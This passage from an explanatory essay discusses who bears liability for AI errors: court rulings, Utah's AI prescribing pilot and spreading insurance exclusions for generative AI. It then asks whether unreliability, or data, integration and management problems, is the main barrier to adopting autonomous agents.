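Under the Canadian and German rulings, the company that ran the product bears the loss from a wrong answer, rather than the person who relied on it or was harmed by it. This gives the company more reason to check the product's answers. Neither ruling dealt with a business that licenses a model from another company. If a shop's AI assistant invents a refund policy, the shop would probably have to pay first, and whether it could recover any of the money would depend on its contract with the developer.

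When a legal filing cites a nonexistent case generated by a language model, courts fine the lawyer who signed the filing, not the company that made the model. ChatGPT's errors in legal research can therefore be expensive for a law firm without directly costing OpenAI anything.

Utah assigns liability for harm in advance. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, companies can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and they must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for problems its system causes. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind the AI will share the signing doctor's usual responsibility, because nobody has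 asked the courts to decide.

Insurance would normally spread these costs, but insurers have started to withdraw cover. Many American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays when they injure somebody, damage property or commit certain other wrongs such as libel. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard clauses excluding generative AI from these policies have been available since January 2026. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the clauses were on thousands of policies by September and that some brokers had not noticed the gap in their clients' cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), published in August, counted 2,369 records of the exclusion in force and found no product from a state-licensed insurer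 that replaced the lost cover.

Such an exclusion raises a company's average cost per uncaught error, even if its assistant makes no more mistakes than before. A large airline can absorb that, but a small firm may have to choose between limiting its assistant and risking a loss it couldn't survive.

Policies that don't mention AI could leave claims in dispute, according to a warning reported by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new explicit exclusions cover, too. Suppose an employee asks a model to draft a safety label, rewrites half of it and leaves out a warning. The insurer and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the resulting injury came from AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes John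 Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers make money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping AI insurable.

### Is reliability the main barrier?

Rabanser and colleagues think unreliable agents may be one reason AI has not yet affected jobs as rapidly as many people predicted. They distinguish tools that help a person from tools that act alone. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name is only annoying, because the programmer reviews its suggestions. An agent that runs an industrial plant has no such reviewer. If Rabanser and colleagues are right, companies can adopt assistants quickly while agents that replace a person's judgement spread slowly.

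The products described here mostly fit that pattern. Coding assistants sell well where programmers can test the result. In VentureBeat's August survey, 42% of the organizations with autonomous agents expected to keep human approval for changes to live systems. Utah lets an AI system prescribe only where mistakes should be mild, and at first a doctor approved every prescription. Epoch's work test also fits the pattern, since none of the leading models met its standard for employees.

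Sales are the best evidence against the claim that unreliability keeps companies from buying AI. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers would hardly have spent twelve times as much on models that were too unreliable to use.

But revenue doesn't measure how much work a model does alone. A company whose programmers review every line pays Anthropic the same price per token as one whose agents release code unchecked. The growth could even support the view that reliability matters, if customers spent more because the newer models failed less often. The sales figures don't show whether spending rose for that reason or because of better abilities or more marketing.

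Other analysts put most of the blame on data, integration and management. For a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. Interviewees commonly said that leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem to be solved, and that the organisation lacked the necessary data. The interviews came before most companies used agents, and engineers may be more willing to blame managers than their own systems. But Splunk's 2026 survey also found management problems, with 38% of respondents saying that their organisation hadn't decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

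Vendors' figures deserve more caution. ChatSee claims that hallucination causes under 10% of failures, but it has a commercial interest in how its customers explain their failures, and the figure depends on what ChatSee counts as a hallucination. Even if the figure is right, it wouldn't show that reliability is a minor problem, because an agent that drops a rule or loses track of an order is also unreliable.

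It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. If a shop's AI assistant retrieves and quotes last year's returns policy, an analyst would call this a data problem, while a customer would call the assistant unreliable. A better model might notice that the old policy conflicts with the current one, but deleting the old policy is easier.

Some human review would remain even if models almost never failed. Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, and Utah requires a physician's name on each prescription. Rabanser and colleagues accept that human, social and organizational factors also slow adoption, and cite legal services as an example of how serious these can be. They present reliability as one barrier among several, which is easier to defend than calling it the main one.

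Unreliability is no longer the main barrier to selling AI tools to people who check the results. It is probably still the main barrier for tasks in which an uncaught error is expensive and checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, because automating them saves a company little until it can stop checking. For the many tasks in between, such as routine customer service, the evidence is too thin to say whether unreliability is a bigger barrier than poor data, unclear responsibility or the effort of connecting a model to old systems.

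Utah's pilots may soon offer better evidence, because the state has published the level of agreement at which physicians can review less. If Nolla Health's system reaches that level and physicians review less without more harm, reliability will have been the barrier for this narrow task. If it reaches that level but doctors or insurers still insist on a person approving every prescription, something other than reliability was the barrier.
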